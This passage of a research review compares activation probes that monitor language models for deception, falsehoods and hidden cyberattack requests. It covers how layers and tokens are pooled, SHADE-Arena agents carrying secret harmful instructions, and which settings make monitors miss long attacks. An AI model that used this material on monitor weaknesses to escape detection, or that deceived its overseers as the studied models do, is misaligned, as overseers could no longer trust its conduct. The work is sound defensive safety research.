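*Telling FIBS* tested several ways of combining layers on one dataset. FAR.AI's researchers collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the model should know is false from what it has already read. They trained four kinds of probe on the states at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth:

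- The linear ensemble trains one linear probe per layer and averages the six scores.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with a small two-layer network for each layer.
- The covariance probe concatenates the six states at each token and projects them to 64 numbers. It then classifies the conversation from the average of these numbers and from how they vary together across tokens.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

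The main test used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and sometimes also has secret instructions to do something harmful. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They answered "No" in one copy of the text and "Yes" in another, and used the difference between the probe's scores on the two copies, which cancels whatever the copies share.

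The table gives the results for Kimi K3. The validation column refers to held-out conversations from the training collection.

| Probe | Tokens read | Trained parameters | Validation AUROC | SHADE-Arena AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last | 43,014 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | Last | 11,013,126 | 0.917 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | All in the final two turns | 5,538,177 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
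| Axial | All in the final two turns | 8,134,401 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The MLP ensemble does worse than the covariance probe despite having twice as many parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain these differences. Part of the MLP ensemble's disadvantage comes from training settings chosen on another model, since better settings raised its validation AUROC to 0.946. The validation figures for both ensembles are also averages over six separate probes, so they may understate how well the averaged score performs.

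The training data doesn't explain the differences either, because all four probes were trained on the same conversations. More data did generally help, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full training set of about 153,000 conversations.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the two remaining differences. The ensembles average scores and read one token, while the covariance and axial probes combine the layers jointly and read many tokens. To separate these effects, one could test a probe that concatenates the six layers at the last token only, and another that reads many tokens at each layer but averages the six scores.

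Combining layers jointly also wasn't always necessary. On the other larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 of one another on SHADE-Arena. In detecting politically motivated falsehoods, all four had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Apart from the Kimi K3 result, the joint probes helped most clearly in detecting whether a model had abandoned its own answer to follow a hint.

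All four probes read the same six layers, and the researchers' search over training settings didn't vary which layers the probes read. The results therefore don't show how much reading six layers improves on reading one, or whether adding a seventh would help.

### Monitors that read one layer or a band

For Google's monitor, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't explain this choice, and they list not having compared these probes with all-layer probes as a limitation.

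They varied how the probe combines tokens instead. The table shows results for prompts that hide an attack request in a very large amount of code, along with the weighted error over all tests. The first three probes were trained only on short conversations.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
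| Attention over tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window counts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention over tokens, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

In these long prompts, a few harmful sentences barely change an average over all the tokens. Taking the highest-scoring window instead detects nearly all of the attacks using the same layer, so the monitor did not need another layer. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

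The probe with windows costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of requests where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

Rozenfeld and colleagues used a band of neighbouring layers for their monitor. It looks for 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and raises an alarm when certain combinations occur. They tried four bands in Mistral 7B, and layers 13 to 26 of 32 worked best, which they note agrees with earlier work on where models represent abstract meaning. They compared the bands only with one another, so the test doesn't show whether one good layer, or an average over the band, would have done as well.

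The type of activation also made a large difference. On average, monitors using attention outputs detected 95.5% of the misuse and wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary conversations, while monitors using activations from inside the MLPs detected 82.3% and wrongly flagged 20.4%. The MLP activations contained four times as many numbers per layer, so giving a monitor more numbers doesn't necessarily improve it.

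### Where safety signals appear

One layer may not be enough for a safety monitor, because different safety-relevant signals can peak at different depths. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same method to look for three signals in Llama 3.1 8B. For each signal, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on the training data. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 of 32, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) at layer 19, and high-stakes situations at layer 20. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to develop.

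The best layer also differs between models. Bajwa and Poesio compare their results on a smaller model with two earlier studies of 70-billion-parameter models. For deception, the best layer is 38% of the way through the smaller model, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used layer 22 of 80 (28%). For high stakes, it is 63% of the way through the smaller model, while McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of 80 (39%). Some of the difference may come from the method, because McKenzie and colleagues ranked layers by accuracy instead of AUROC and used a different kind of probe.

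Whether an answer is correct seems easier to read from later layers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found the best layer at 65% to 70% of depth in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their figures for a fifth model contradict each other. They tested only depths from 60% to 90%, so an earlier peak is possible. In two of the models, the correctness directions for factual questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions were nearly orthogonal. A monitor can therefore read the right layer and still miss the signal because its probe learned the direction from another kind of question.

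Deception can be read from a wide range of layers. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. In *Telling FIBS*, linear probes at all six depths learned to detect falsehoods in every model, with a training loss of at most 0.51, well below that of guessing. But averaging the states across layers also requires the signal to keep the same direction, and these results don't show that it does.

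Near-perfect scores across many layers can also hide differences between them. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe had an AUROC of only 0.71 on conversations in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. Ten layers were nearly tied on the training data, but they could differ considerably on these harder conversations. It would be safer to choose layers by testing them on a kind of deception that the training data lacks.

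Signals confined to a few layers are harder to find. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) provides the best candidate. They told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention a concept, kept only the responses that didn't mention it, and tested whether probes could still detect the concept. At layer 3, the probes' average score at the last token was 0.28 higher than for prompts without the concept. The difference was largest in roughly the first four layers and then faded.

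When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the activations over all tokens, however, the concept remained detectable through nearly all the layers. This is not very surprising, because the prompt itself names the concept. The fading at the last token doesn't prove that the information disappeared there, because the probes learned from prompts that evoke the concept directly, and later layers may represent a forbidden concept along a different direction.

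Neighbouring layers can differ abruptly. In the earlier study of preferences in Gemma 3 27B, for example, replacing a state after layer 34 almost never changed the model's choice. A monitor of intentions might need to account for whether a state comes from before or after such a change.

There is less evidence on what happens when a developer updates a model. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, but their measures concern only the next token. Until someone tests safety probes this way, the cautious approach is to repeat the search for the best layers after every update.

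### Has pooling hidden a safety signal?

In the clearest case of an average hiding a safety signal, the linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the long cyberattack prompts. This confirms that dilution can ruin a real monitor, but it doesn't show that averaging over layers does the same.

In the test on Claude, which used real attacks, probes with fewer layers missed attacks that the full probe caught, but those probes left layers out instead of merging them. On Kimi K3, averaging the scores of six layers did worse than combining the layers jointly, but the joint probes also read more tokens. The comparison of hallucination probes by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, kept the token fixed, and averaging the scores of all layers was only slightly worse than using the best single layer.

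Other findings make a larger loss plausible. If the forbidden concept is readable at the last token in only four of 32 layers, averaging the states from all layers leaves at most an eighth of the signal. A monitor that starts at 30% of the model's depth, or reads only the middle layer, would miss those four layers, though it might still detect the concept at other tokens. The truth probes described earlier also suggest a risk, because they ranked negated statements the wrong way round in early layers. The researchers did not, in either case, build the pooled monitor and show that it failed.

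Averaging layers could plausibly hide a safety signal that appears in only a few of them, because the other layers dilute it. Several signals are this short-lived, but no experiment described here shows an average over layers missing a safety signal that separate layers reveal on the same tokens.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether averaging across layers hides a signal. They could train one probe on the mean of all layers' states and another on the concatenated states, using the same tokens and conversations, and set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. They could then look at the harmful conversations that only the concatenated probe catches. If a probe on a single layer also catches most of these, and probes on the neighbouring layers don't, the mean has hidden a short-lived signal. If probes on many layers catch them, the mean probably failed for another reason,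 such as a change in the signal's direction or scale between layers.

### A log that keeps the choice open

A developer who stores only the average state can't run this experiment later or recover the separate layers after an incident. Storing every layer avoids the problem but takes a great deal of space. The table gives estimates for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers of 8,192 dimensions, assuming two bytes per activation or score.

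| What the log keeps | Per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 4 bytes | 4 GB |
| One probe score per layer | 160 bytes | 160 GB |
| The mean state, or one layer's state | 16 KB | 16.4 TB |
| The states of six layers | 98 KB | 98 TB |
| The states of all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1,310 TB |

The most efficient way to keep every layer available is to store the text and recompute the activations when someone needs them. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this for training probes, because moving activations out of the accelerator's memory took far longer than recomputing them. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk, and attribute the disagreement to storing only one layer themselves.

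A rough calculation shows why recomputing is practical. Processing a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which take about six minutes on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Loading the stored states of all 80 layers for the same tokens takes more than four minutes at 5 GB per second.

A practical log could therefore store the exact tokens of every conversation, including any hidden instructions, along with the model version and numerical settings. It would also store each layer's probe score separately, so a developer could later drop a layer or change its weight. For a random sample of one conversation in 1,000, it would also store the states of all layers. For a billion tokens, this comes to about 1.5 TB, less than a tenth of the space needed for the mean state of every token.

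The random sample also lets the developer check the recomputation. If the recomputed states differ noticeably from the stored ones, the software or the settings have changed. The sample will contain few rare events, so it makes sense to store the full states of flagged conversations as well. But the current monitor already catches those conversations. To study the ones it misses, the developer needs the stored text and a copy of the model's original weights, which must be kept for as long as the log.
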